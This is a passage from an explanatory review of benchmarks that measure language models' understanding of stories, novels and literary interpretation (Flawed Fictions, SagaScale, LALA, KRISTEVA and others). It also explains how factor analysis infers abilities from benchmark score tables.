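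More reasoning effort made almost no difference to o1's scores. It made o3-mini more accurate at judging whether a story has a plot hole, but lowered its score when it also had to locate the plot hole. The gap between the two scores is the share of stories for which the model correctly reported a plot hole but pointed to the wrong sentences. For o3-mini, this share grew from 3% at low effort to 16% at high effort. Only half of the stories have plot holes, so the high-effort figure amounts to about a third of the flawed stories.

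A harder version of the test, with 200 fairy tales averaging 2,703 words, shows the problem more clearly. The best model, o1, scored 61%. At high effort, o3-mini scored 45% when asked only whether a story had a plot hole, and 7% when it also had to locate it. Correctly clearing an unedited story earns credit on both measures, so o3-mini must have been wrong about at least 85% of the unedited stories, apparently because it found plot holes almost everywhere. This resembles its results on ParaphrasedToMi, where more effort made it worse at recognising correct beliefs.

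#### False alarms

Ahuja and colleagues examined the mistakes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. The models mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency, miscounted the characters still alive, and treated magic in fairy tales as a logical error. In one story, a character says he "will not try any suit more than once" and then tries on several suits, which Claude called a contradiction. Human readers seldom made such mistakes, but they overlooked real plot holes more often than the models did.

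Models can also create plot holes by leaving out a cause. In one fairy tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, its brothers wake it, and it chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chased the prince while it was supposed to be asleep.

These scores date from April 2025, and the leading models of 2026 seem to have no published results on the same test. Related work in 2026 has looked mainly at stories that models write. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduced ConStory-Bench, which asks models to write long stories and uses a language model to check them for contradictions. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared a similar automatic judge with human readers on 36 stories. The readers confirmed four of the eight errors the judge reported, and the judge missed one other error. The sample is small, but it suggests that false alarms are still a problem.

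### Registering a contradiction without reporting it

A model may internally register a contradiction without reporting it. de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used 25 pairs of nearly identical stories, one of which contains a contradiction in each pair. In one story, Mary is a strict vegetarian but later orders a cheeseburger.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of four open models at the sentence where the contradiction appears. The classifier told the two versions apart about 80% of the time. They then asked these models and two reasoning models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7.

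| Model | Coherent version | Contradictory version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Most of the models rated a contradictory story almost as highly as a coherent one. Reasoning did not reliably help. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did no better than Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B did much better than Qwen2.5-7B, but it is also a newer model with different training. The models were better at detecting events that broke the expectations of a setting than actions that broke a character's established traits, a difference human readers did not show. The models may therefore have relied partly on general knowledge about the world instead of keeping track of the story.

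### Training a model to find plot holes

In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 70% of the stories in Flawed Fictions. The reward was 1 for correctly identifying whether a story had a plot hole and 0 otherwise. On a held-out 15%, or about 62 stories, the model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 88.7%.

The reasoning in this task differs from mathematical working. A typical step in a school mathematics problem is that two $15 helmets cost $30, which anyone can check without reading the rest of the solution. In one of the paper's examples from Flawed Fictions, one step in the model's reasoning is that a little girl who had no bed at the start later returns to her small bed in a shelter. To check this step, a reader has to compare distant parts of the story and consider whether anything in between could explain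 the bed.

However, the trained model needed very little of this reasoning. Its average response shrank from 400 tokens to 115. When the researchers added a penalty for length, accuracy rose to 91.9% with an average of 17 tokens, hardly enough to describe a contradiction. Another version, which could replace written steps with internal vectors, reached 93.5% with six tokens.

These scores are far above the 76% that English students achieved on a sample of the same benchmark. Training may have taught the model to report contradictions that it already registered internally, as the models in de Langis and colleagues' study did. Or the model may have learned a shortcut. A language model rewrote part of every flawed story in Flawed Fictions but no part of the others, so a change in writing style could give away the answer.

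The benchmark's method offers a way to test this, because its second step produces a complete rewritten story in which the changed fact is consistent throughout. If the trained model reported plot holes in these stories too, it would probably be detecting the rewriting. Asking it to locate the errors would also help, but Gurung and colleagues trained and tested it only on the yes-or-no question.

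Part of the gain can also come from models giving valid answers more often. A second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, scored 33% before training and 60% after training with the version that uses internal vectors. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 50%, so many of its responses before training may have contained no valid answer.

#### Predicting the next chapter

Few story tasks have a yes-or-no answer, and *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) found no established reinforcement learning method for writing stories. Gurung and colleagues tried a method that uses a real book as the standard. The model reads the previous chapter, a summary of the earlier ones, notes on the characters and a short synopsis of what comes next, then writes a plan for the next chapter. The 30 books in the dataset came out in 2024 or later,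 so the model is less likely to have memorised them.

The reward depends on whether the plan makes the real next chapter easier to predict. A second copy of the model measures the chapter's perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual words. The improvement *I* is the percentage by which the plan reduces perplexity.

*I* = 100 × (perplexity without plan − perplexity with plan) / perplexity without plan

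With this reward alone, the model wrote general advice that would fit any book, such as that the chapter should be interesting. So the researchers subtracted from the reward half of the improvement that the same plan produced for a random chapter from another book.

reward = *I*(real next chapter) − 0.5 × *I*(random chapter)

For example, if a plan reduces the perplexity of the real chapter from 20 to 19.8, the improvement is 1%. If it also reduces the perplexity of the random chapter from 20 to 19.9, that improvement is 0.5%, and the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

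Training raised the average reward tenfold, from 0.067 to 0.666, but even the better plans made the real chapter only slightly easier to predict. Human judges also preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans, though there were only 20 comparisons for each pair of methods. Good planning requires some understanding of characters. In one example, the model described Rose as rebellious and sarcastic, and predicted from this that she would continue to challenge authority. But a model could also improve at planning by learning what usually happens in novels.

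Neither kind of narrative training noticeably reduced the model's scores in mathematics or general knowledge. This suggests that training on stories need not harm mathematical ability, but it does not show whether training on mathematics harms the understanding of stories.

### Novels: finding the passage and understanding it

A model can fail a question about a novel because it did not find the relevant passage or because it did not understand it. Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, help to separate these problems. They wrote 1,124 questions about 103 novels with the help of a language model and encyclopedia articles, and removed any question that one of four leading models could answer without the book. They then tested models in three ways:

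- **Supplied passages:** every model receives the same three short extracts, which a search program has selected.
- **Own search:** the model can search the book up to eight times.
- **Full novel:** the model receives the whole text.

The table shows percentage accuracy, first without reasoning and then with it. It omits full-novel scores for models that could not fit most of the books into their input.

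| Model | Supplied passages | Own search | Full novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 43.5 → 47.1 | 52.9 → 53.6 | 68.0 → 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off → on | 47.6 → 48.3 | 61.9 → 63.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking off → on | 47.2 → 47.6 | 63.5 → 64.8 | – |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off → on | 44.8 → 46.0 | 50.4 → 46.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4 → 48.8 | 52.5 → 40.3 | – |

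With supplied passages, thinking helped all four models in which it can be turned on and off, but by no more than 3.6 points. This setting underestimates differences in comprehension because the passages often do not contain the answer. The models were all right or all wrong on two-thirds of the questions, so Gemini's gain must come from the remaining third, where it amounts to about 11 points. Some of that gain could come from lucky guesses, since the models were also allowed to decline to answer.

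Thinking raised Gemini's score by 4.5 points when it had the whole novel, only slightly more than when it received the passages. Thinking may therefore have mostly helped it use the text and done little to help it find the right part. The same comparison isn't possible for any other model in the study.

The reasoning model R1 scored 12 points lower than V3 when it had to search for passages itself, but almost the same when it was given them, so its deficit seems to come from searching rather than reading. Du and colleagues found that overconfident models tended to search worse, probably because they stopped too early.

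Fiction.liveBench separates length from comprehension in another way. It has 36 questions about 30 stories, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, and each story comes in several lengths that keep the important details. If a model answers correctly on the short version but not on the long one, length is the likely problem. In 2025, o3 scored 100% at 128,000 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near perfect performance on long context benchmark*. The smaller reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini were far behind, so learning to reason is not enough for a model to handle a long story. *LongBench Pro* (2026), which tested 46 models on long texts of many kinds, found that thinking helped mainly the models trained to reason.

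## Literary interpretation before and after reasoning training

Reasoning models have no consistent advantage in interpreting literature. On LALA, a 2026 benchmark of open-ended questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3, but a Mistral reasoning model did no better than its non-reasoning counterpart. Neither result isolates the effect of RLVR, because the models in each pair also differ in other parts of their training. Interpretation is harder to grade than mathematics or story comprehension because a good reading can differ from the official answer.

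### How LALA works

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about language, logic and literature. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote the questions and an ideal answer to each.

One literary question concerns a speech that Shakespeare's Othello gives just after his wife Desdemona leaves. He calls her an "excellent wretch", declares that he loves her, and adds "when I love thee not / Chaos is come again". The model is asked to explain how the speech demonstrates his jealous suspicions. According to the ideal answer, the speech doesn't demonstrate them, because Othello has no suspicions yet and "wretch" is a term of tenderness, as the eighteenth-century critic Samuel Johnson pointed out.

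The average score on this question was 29%. A model can fail it by misreading the speech or by accepting the question's false premise. If the model would have correctly answered a neutral question about Othello's feelings, the problem is how it handles false premises, not how it interprets the play.

Six of the experts who had written ideal answers marked the responses for accuracy, relevance and how fully they covered the ideal answer. A mark of 0 meant little or no successful analysis, 1 meant substantial analysis that was incomplete or partly wrong, and 2 meant a satisfactory answer. A model's score is its average mark as a percentage of 2, so a model that gets 1 on every question scores the same as one that gets 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

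In a second run, the models answered up to ten rewordings of each of 222 questions, for a total of 2,131 prompts. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3 14B, graded these answers with the same rubric. The human judges scored Claude Fable 5 highest on the 222 questions, at 72.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59.9%.

### Reasoning models and their relatives

Two model families in LALA include a base model, an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model. In the DeepSeek family, V3 is the chat model and R1 is the reasoning model. In Mistral's Ministral family, Instruct is the chat model and Reasoning is the reasoning model. The table shows Foster and colleagues' percentage scores. The human judges marked answers to the original questions, and Sol marked answers to the reworded ones.

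| Family and judge | Base model | Chat model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, human judges | 2.7 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek, Sol | 7.9 | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Ministral 14B, human judges | 2.5 | 34.9 | 29.7 |
| Ministral 14B, Sol | 7.5 | 27.9 | 19.3 |

With human judges, R1 leads V3 by 8.6 points, and Ministral Reasoning trails Instruct by 5.2. Foster and colleagues give no margin of error for these gaps, but their margins for the gaps between base and post-trained models are about five points either way. If a similar margin applies here, R1's lead is probably real, and Ministral Reasoning's deficit could be due to the choice of questions.

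The wider Ministral gap in the reworded run comes from missing answers. The reasoning model gave no readable answer to 757 of the 2,131 prompts (35.5%), and each failure scored zero. When Foster and colleagues excluded these failures, 199 questions still had at least one usable answer. On those questions, Sol scored Reasoning at 29.8% and Instruct at 28.3%. The two models perform about equally well on this measure, although the comparison may overstate Reasoning's performance if it tended to fail on prompts it would have answered badly.

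Missing answers do not explain the deficit with human judges, because Ministral Reasoning left no blanks in the original run. That run used a temperature of 1, which allows some randomness in the choice of each token. The reworded run used a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most probable token. Reasoning models can get stuck repeating themselves at temperature 0, so this setting may have caused many of the failures.

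Neither pair is a before-and-after test of RLVR. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's technical report, the reasoning model is not a further-trained version of Instruct. Both start from the same base model. Instruct then went through SFT and preference training. The reasoning model went through four stages:

1. SFT on examples that included long worked reasoning in mathematics, code, general conversation and other subjects.
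2. GRPO on mathematics, code and visual problems.
3. GRPO on general requests, with a language model marking each answer against a checklist.
4. Preference training on its final answers, with the reasoning removed.

R1 and V3 share only a base model, and R1's training included examples of writing. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions. R1's better literary answers could come from the writing examples, from the reward model, or from writing out its reasoning before it answered.

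### Does post-training add skills one at a time?

Foster and colleagues conclude that post-training adds linguistic skills piecemeal, without producing a general ability to interpret language, citing uneven results across subjects. Scores from human judges averaged 45.3% for logic, 39.2% for linguistics and 36.9% for "textuality", which includes literature. Literary analysis alone averaged 35.1%, and questions with misleading premises or deliberately altered wording averaged 25.4%.

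These averages cover all 17 models, so they show which questions were hard, but not whether a model that is good at logic also tends to be good at literature. The averages could look exactly the same if every model had a single general ability and literary questions were simply harder. The statistical test for a common ability, which the next section explains, needs each model's score in each subject.

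Some other published results suggest that the skills rise together. Each question has keywords naming the skills it tests, such as recognising irony, and the human judges' marks also give a score for each skill. The table shows how often each group of models received full credit for a skill.

| Subject | 12 open post-trained models (%) | 3 proprietary models (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 47.1 | 73.3 | 26.2 |
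| Linguistics | 34.1 | 61.1 | 27.0 |
| Textuality | 27.4 | 52.5 | 25.1 |

The stronger group leads by almost the same margin in all three subjects. This does not prove that the models have a general ability, because many questions count towards more than one subject, which makes the margins more similar, and group averages can hide individual models with unusual profiles. Still, one might expect the margins to vary more if post-training added skills separately.

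Another of the paper's arguments is that larger models did not give significantly more partly correct answers. This is weak evidence about how models acquire skills. As a model improves, some failures become partly correct and some partly correct answers become fully correct, so the number of partly correct answers can stay the same.

The base models' scores of less than 3% are also weak evidence that they lacked the skills. The base models had different prompts and shorter output limits than the post-trained models, and a base model may continue a question instead of answering it. Foster and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found that models were more reliable at recognising grammatical distinctions than at answering direct questions about them. LALA does show that post-training makes a model far better at explaining what it can recognise.

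Every model failed a question about Hamlet's best-known soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot. The human judges wanted an explanation of how the new style changed the meaning and turned the speech into a parody, and they gave all 17 answers zero. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice, which may reflect caution about safety more than a poor grasp of style.

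### Close reading and poetry with fixed answers

Close reading means building an argument about a text from the details of its language. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) turned 49 student essays from an introductory literature course into 1,331 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover eleven tasks, from locating a stylistic feature to explaining how it relates to its historical context. A question in this format about the narrator in the first section, who says six times that she bears her sister no grudge, might offer four explanations of why she repeats herself.

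The reasoning models scored slightly lower than their non-reasoning counterparts. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 66.8% to GPT-4o's 67.5%, and o1-mini scored 64.1% to GPT-4o-mini's 66.9%. Phi-4, a model with only 14 billion parameters and no long reasoning, had the best score, 69.7%. Sui and colleagues note that o1-preview did well on three of the four tasks that combine several steps. Across those three tasks, it answered seven more of the 175 questions correctly than GPT-4o did.

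These results are harder to interpret because language models helped write the questions. GPT-4o extracted the correct answers from the essays, and o1-preview wrote the wrong options for 1,178 of the questions. A difference in style between the two models could reveal the correct answer, and o1-preview's own score may be unusually high or low because it wrote the wrong options.

Three doctoral students in the humanities averaged 65.6% on a sample of the questions. When they answered the same questions, their agreement was between 0.52 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Sui and colleagues report that people beat the best model on ten of the eleven tasks, but this comparison uses the highest of three people's scores on each task, sometimes based on very few questions.

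*Do Large Language Models Perform Well on Comprehending Poetic Logic* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-controlled comparison, because it tests the same models with thinking on and off. It uses 800 modern Chinese poems by six contemporary poets. The models had to reorder shuffled stanzas or lines, or choose a missing image or line. The table shows percentage accuracy with thinking off and then on.

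| Model | Order of stanzas | Order of lines | Missing image | Missing line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.0 → 50.0 | 49.3 → 67.6 | 66.1 → 76.1 | 37.2 → 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.0 → 54.6 | 51.0 → 76.6 | 72.9 → 79.9 | 42.1 → 45.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.4 → 56.9 | 63.0 → 71.5 | 75.3 → 79.8 | 48.9 → 48.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.5 → 57.6 | 56.1 → 77.7 | 69.0 → 76.5 | 42.2 → 44.9 |

Thinking raised every model's overall average by 4.4 to 11.2 points. The average gain was 18.5 points for ordering lines but only 2.3 for choosing a missing line. A model can order lines by trying different arrangements and checking each for consistency. Choosing a missing line may depend more on a sense of what suits the poem, especially since the poets who edited the questions rewrote wrong options that could be ruled out by their imagery alone.

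Thinking also seems to help with figures of speech. Kou and colleagues found significant gains on a test of figurative language at every size of Qwen3 they tried, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. But each question in all these tests has one intended answer. Lan and colleagues' editors removed blanks that several images could reasonably fill, so their benchmark leaves out the cases in which readers might differ.

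### When a good interpretation gets no credit

LALA's question about Othello shows what can go wrong with a single official answer. The ideal answer relies on Johnson for the meaning of "wretch". But in the entry after the one on "wretch" in his notes on *Othello* (1765), Johnson takes "when I love thee not" to mean the moments when Othello's love is "suspended by suspicion". A model that offered this interpretation would contradict the ideal answer.

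The critic A. C. Bradley disagreed, pointing out in *Shakespearean Tragedy* (1905) that Othello is so happy that he has forgotten Iago's earlier hint about Desdemona, and Iago has to begin again. On this view, the line means that chaos would return if Othello ever stopped loving her. Bradley's reading fits the scene better and supports LALA's answer. Still, a model that argued carefully for Johnson's reading would have produced respectable literary criticism, and would probably have scored 0 or 1.

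Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, found a similar case. They gave models a whole novel and a piece of published criticism with one quotation removed, and asked for the missing quotation. One piece discusses the trial in *Frankenstein* at which Elizabeth speaks up for the servant Justine. A human expert and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose the sentence describing the public's reaction to her speech. The critic had quoted a line about Frankenstein's own despairing imagination, so both answers counted as wrong.

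Some rejected answers are bad. In a passage on *The Scarlet Letter*, the critic accuses Hawthorne of presenting the villain, Chillingworth, melodramatically. The expert correctly chose the sentences in which horror twists across Chillingworth's face like a snake. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.1 all chose a much less melodramatic description of his build and uneven shoulders.

On the 40 pieces that the expert attempted, Gemini scored 62.5% and the expert 55.0%. Among the other models, reasoning models did not always score higher. On the full set of 292 pieces, GPT-4.1 scored 51.0% without long reasoning, while the reasoning models o3 and R1 scored 50.7% and 29.1%.

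LALA tries to allow for more than one good answer. When a literary question has several reasonable interpretations, the judges look for the points that the question's author considered necessary, in any wording. About 50 of the ideal answers are only examples, and for these the judges compare the response with the question itself. Some questions are about ambiguity. In one, a speaker with a lot of backstory to tell gets the reply "Drop the lore man", which could mean "tell me" or "leave it out". Full credit requires both readings. R1 insisted on "leave it out", and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview preferred "tell me".

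The mark still depends on the author's list of necessary points. In Sol's detailed scores for literary analysis, answers earned 83.7% of the available marks for relevance, 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for covering the ideal answer. Low coverage could mean that the answers had little substance, or that they included reasonable points the author had not listed.

#### Judging the support for a reading

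Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, propose a different way to mark interpretations. They observe that a scholar can reject a reading and still recognise that it is well argued. Their example is a story by Karen Blixen in which an elderly woman, Madam Bæk, reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader could be right to connect the biblical image with her failing health and approaching death. Another could also be right to find it funny, since she seems ready to inspect heaven as practically as she inspects the city.

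They suggest that experts judge three things separately:

- whether the response contains errors, such as invented quotations
- how well it connects accurate evidence to its reading and deals with alternatives
- how plausible each expert finds the reading

A defence of Johnson's view of Othello might then do well on the first two, but the experts might disagree about the third. An answer claiming that Othello already had proof of Desdemona's guilt would fail on the first.

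Hershcovich and colleagues also propose that experts challenge a model's reading to see whether the model revises weak claims and keeps strong ones. A model could otherwise learn to imitate a scholar's caution, or to give up a sound reading whenever someone objects. The proposal is untested, and they acknowledge that researchers need to establish whether experts can reliably judge the quality of an argument apart from its conclusion. It would also require far more human work than LALA, which needed only one human mark per answer.

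### Can a language model mark the answers?

Language models are much cheaper judges than experts. In LALA, the human judges and Sol ranked the 17 models almost identically. They agreed on which model was better in 132 of the 136 pairs, and their rank correlation was 0.988, where 1 means identical rankings.

Their marks for individual questions were much less similar. Across pairs of model and question, the correlation between the human mark and Sol's average mark was 0.619, and the two differed by at least one point out of two in 20.7% of cases. On one question, the models averaged 88% from the human judges and 2% from Sol. On another, they averaged 0% from the human judges and 47% from Sol.

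Both results can be true because errors in individual marks largely cancel over 222 questions, as long as the errors do not favour particular models. Differences in the answers may also explain part of the disagreement, since Sol marked responses to the reworded questions. Some rewordings changed the task. For example, a request for a "Miltonic sonnet", which is a specific form, became a request for a sonnet inspired by Milton.

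Qwen3 14B was a less reliable judge. It ranked GPT-OSS 120B second, while the human judges and Sol ranked it eleventh. One question describes a man in a bright shirt who gives a friend a gardener's telephone number. Asked where he got "this number", he says he picked it up in a vintage shop, taking "number" in its other sense of an eye-catching item of clothing. GPT-OSS explained the joke with a vinyl record that appears nowhere in the story. Qwen gave this explanation full marks for identifying a double meaning, while Sol gave it zero.

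Other work on literary texts shows the same contrast between rankings and individual marks. In *Better Literary Translation* (2026), four language models agreed on 88.9% of comparisons between translation systems, but rank correlations between their marks for individual translations ranged from 0.36 to 0.62. *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, found that no model's marks matched human ratings satisfactorily for emotion or attractiveness.

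The difference matters for training as well as testing, because GRPO needs a judge that can identify the better answers to a single question. A judge that is accurate only on average over hundreds of questions would often reward the worse ones. Training with imperfect judges can still help somewhat. In *Better Literary Translation*, GRPO with a reward model scored slightly higher than SFT on all three of the paper's measures.

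It is hard to say how closely a model judge should match a human one, because LALA has only one human mark per answer and so cannot show how often two experts would agree. Human and model judges could also see which model had written each answer. Sol ranked itself second, one place higher than the human judges ranked it, although Sol and the human judges marked different answers.

Sol's scores were lower than the human judges', especially for literature. Its average was two points lower for propositional logic and nine points lower for literary analysis, which widened the gap between the two subjects from 13 points to 20. If experts and Sol marked the same answers without seeing the models' names, the results would show how much of the extra seven points comes from the judge.

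## How factor analysis finds abilities behind benchmark scores

Factor analysis infers the abilities behind benchmark scores from which scores rise and fall together across many models. Even when one general factor accounts for most of the variation, a single score can describe a model poorly. In the example below, one component accounts for 75% of the variation in four tests, yet the tests measure two separate abilities, and models with the same average can have quite different strengths.

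### From scores to correlations

Factor analysis starts from a benchmark matrix, a table with models as rows, benchmarks or individual questions as columns, and scores in the cells. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, every AI evaluation ultimately produces a table like this.

The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on one test predict those on the other perfectly, and 0 means that a high score on one is no sign of a high score on the other. Suppose that many models take two mathematics tests (M1 and M2) and two social tests (S1 and S2), with these results:

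| | M1 | M2 | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| M2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| S1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| S2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Correlations do not depend on how hard the tests are. If every model lost 20 points on S1, the correlations in the table would stay the same. LALA's lower average marks for literature than for logic therefore could not show whether the two subjects depend on different abilities.

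### The factor model

The factor model explains correlations by abilities that nobody can observe directly. Each test is first rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A language model's score on test *j* is then

*x*ⱼ = *λ*ⱼ₁*f*₁ + *λ*ⱼ₂*f*₂ + … + *e*ⱼ

Each *f* is a factor, the language model's level of some ability, on the same scale. Each *λ* is a loading, which is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The last term, *e*, is the unique part, which covers everything that affects only this test, such as luck or badly worded questions.

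The unique parts are assumed to be unrelated to the factors and to one another, so tests correlate only through the factors. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, derives what this implies. With one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

*r*ⱼₖ = *λ*ⱼ*λ*ₖ

With several factors, which may themselves be correlated, the implied table of correlations is

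*R* = *ΛΦΛ*ᵀ + *Ψ*

where *Λ* contains the loadings, *Φ* the correlations between factors, and *Ψ* the variances of the unique parts.

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the one-factor version in 1904 to explain why children's marks in different school subjects were correlated. If one factor explains the correlations among the four tests here, the correlation of M1 with M2 times that of S1 with S2 should equal the correlation of M1 with S1 times that of M2 with S2, because both products contain the same four loadings. The first product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the second is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so one factor cannot explain the table unless the difference is due to chance.

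The best-fitting single factor has a loading of 0.82 on every test, which implies a correlation of 0.67 for every pair. The residuals, which are the actual correlations minus the implied ones, are +0.13 for pairs of tests in the same subject and −0.07 for pairs in different subjects. This pattern suggests a missing factor.

Two correlated factors leave no residuals if each test has a loading of 0.894 on the ability for its own subject and the two abilities correlate at 0.75.

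- Same subject: 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.80
- Different subjects: 0.894 × 0.75 × 0.894 = 0.60

Each ability then accounts for 80% of the variance of its tests, and the unique parts account for the other 20%.

### Why common rules keep only one factor

Researchers rarely know the number of factors in advance. Many choose it with principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises scores without assuming anything about what caused them. PCA finds the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across models, then the combination that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The variance of each combination is called its eigenvalue.

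| Component | What it measures | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average of all four tests | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | Mathematics minus social | 0.6 | 15% |
| 3 | M1 minus M2 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 4 | S1 minus S2 | 0.2 | 5% |

The eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests (Newsom, 2025, lecture slides), so dividing each eigenvalue by four gives its share.

The Kaiser criterion keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, on the grounds that a component should explain at least as much variance as a single test. The scree test plots the eigenvalues in order and keeps the components before the curve bends. Both rules keep only the first component here. A third rule keeps enough components to explain 80% of the variance, which here means two. According to lecture notes from BYU, none of these rules has a theoretical justification.

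The third rule is right here only by luck. If a single ability produced a correlation of 0.67 between every pair of tests, the first eigenvalue would still be 3.0 and the rule would still keep two components. The first component holds 75% of the variance in both cases, so we can't tell from that figure whether there are one or two abilities. Shalizi warns more generally about variance explained, citing simulations in which a few factors easily "explained" 40% to 50% of the variance in data that did not come from a factor model.

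Unlike PCA, factor analysis separates what the tests share from what is unique to each test. In the correlation table, this means replacing each 1 on the diagonal with the proportion of that test's variance that the factors explain, which is 0.8. The eigenvalues become 2.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the two nonzero values correctly indicate two factors. With real data, we have to estimate the proportions, and the last two eigenvalues would not be exactly zero.

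### What the average hides

Two abilities can correlate at 0.75 across models and still differ considerably within a single model. If each ability is scaled to have a variance of 1, the variance of the gap between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.5, so its standard deviation is about 0.71. The typical gap between a model's two abilities is therefore about 70% as large as the typical spread of models on either one.

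Knowing a model's average does not narrow this down. Because the two abilities vary equally, the average is uncorrelated with the gap. Two models with equal averages could have these abilities, measured in standard deviations above the mean:

| | Mathematics | Social | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

If abilities follow a bell curve, Model A is better than about 80% of models at mathematics but only 56% at social reasoning, and these percentages are reversed for Model B. About a third of models would have a gap at least this large, in either direction.

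However, test scores measure the gap between a model's mathematical and social abilities less reliably than its average ability. If researchers subtract a model's average social score from its average mathematics score, only two-thirds of the variance in the result comes from real differences in ability, compared with 93% for the average of all four tests. Measuring a model's relative strengths as reliably as its overall level therefore takes more tests.

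### Five methods and what they assume

PCA and four kinds of model can all describe scores like these, but they make different assumptions.

| Method | What it assumes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Nothing about underlying abilities | An average, then mathematics minus social |
| Exploratory factor analysis | A number of factors, any of which may affect any test | Two factors, which can be described in many ways |
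| Confirmatory factor analysis | Which factors affect which tests | Loadings of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.75 between abilities |
| Bifactor model | One general factor and separate specific factors | General loadings of 0.77 and specific loadings of 0.45 |
| Multidimensional item response theory | How several abilities affect the chance of answering each question correctly | Requires answers to individual questions |

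In exploratory factor analysis, different sets of factors can fit the data equally well, which is known as the rotation problem. For example, one factor could load 0.84 on every test, and a second, uncorrelated factor could load +0.32 on mathematics tests and −0.32 on social tests. The implied correlations would again be 0.8 and 0.6. Researchers usually choose a version in which each test depends mainly on one factor, then name each factor after the tests with the highest loadings. These names have less support in the data than the number of factors does.

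Four tests are also too few to estimate two exploratory factors. There are six correlations but, by Shalizi's method of counting, seven unknowns.

**Confirmatory factor analysis** avoids this by fixing some loadings at zero. If mathematics tests depend only on mathematical ability and social tests only on social ability, there are five unknowns: four loadings and the correlation between the two abilities. That leaves one prediction to test.

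A more flexible structure can also fit accidental patterns in the data. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of a public leaderboard, checks for this by randomly reassigning questions to benchmarks and refitting the structure. If the structure fits almost as well after the shuffle, its original fit probably has little to do with what the benchmarks measure.

**The bifactor model** attributes 60% of each test's variance in the example to a general factor, 20% to a factor specific to its subject and 20% to the unique part. This division helps show what a general score leaves out. With only two tests per subject, it requires an extra assumption, such as that both tests load equally on their subject's factor.

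The bifactor model normally assumes that its factors are uncorrelated. Federiakin and Wilson (2025) warn in *Identification and Interpretation of the Completely Oblique Rasch Bifactor Model* that this assumption can lead to absurd interpretations. The specific social factor represents only the part of social ability that general ability does not predict. An AI model could be very good at social reasoning and still score below average on this factor if it was even better at everything else.

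In the related second-order model, the general factor affects the tests only through the mathematical and social abilities. *Full-information item bifactor model for mathematical ability assessment* describes this model as a more constrained version of the bifactor model. In the example, the two models fit equally well.

**Multidimensional item response theory (IRT)** uses answers to individual questions instead of total scores. The simplest IRT model, the Rasch model, assumes a single ability, and the chance of a correct answer depends on that ability minus the question's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that, under this model, the total number of correct answers contains all the available information about ability. The Rasch model also implies that a language model more likely than another to get one question right is more likely to get every question right, which is not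 true of Models A and B.

The multidimensional version gives each question a weight for each ability:

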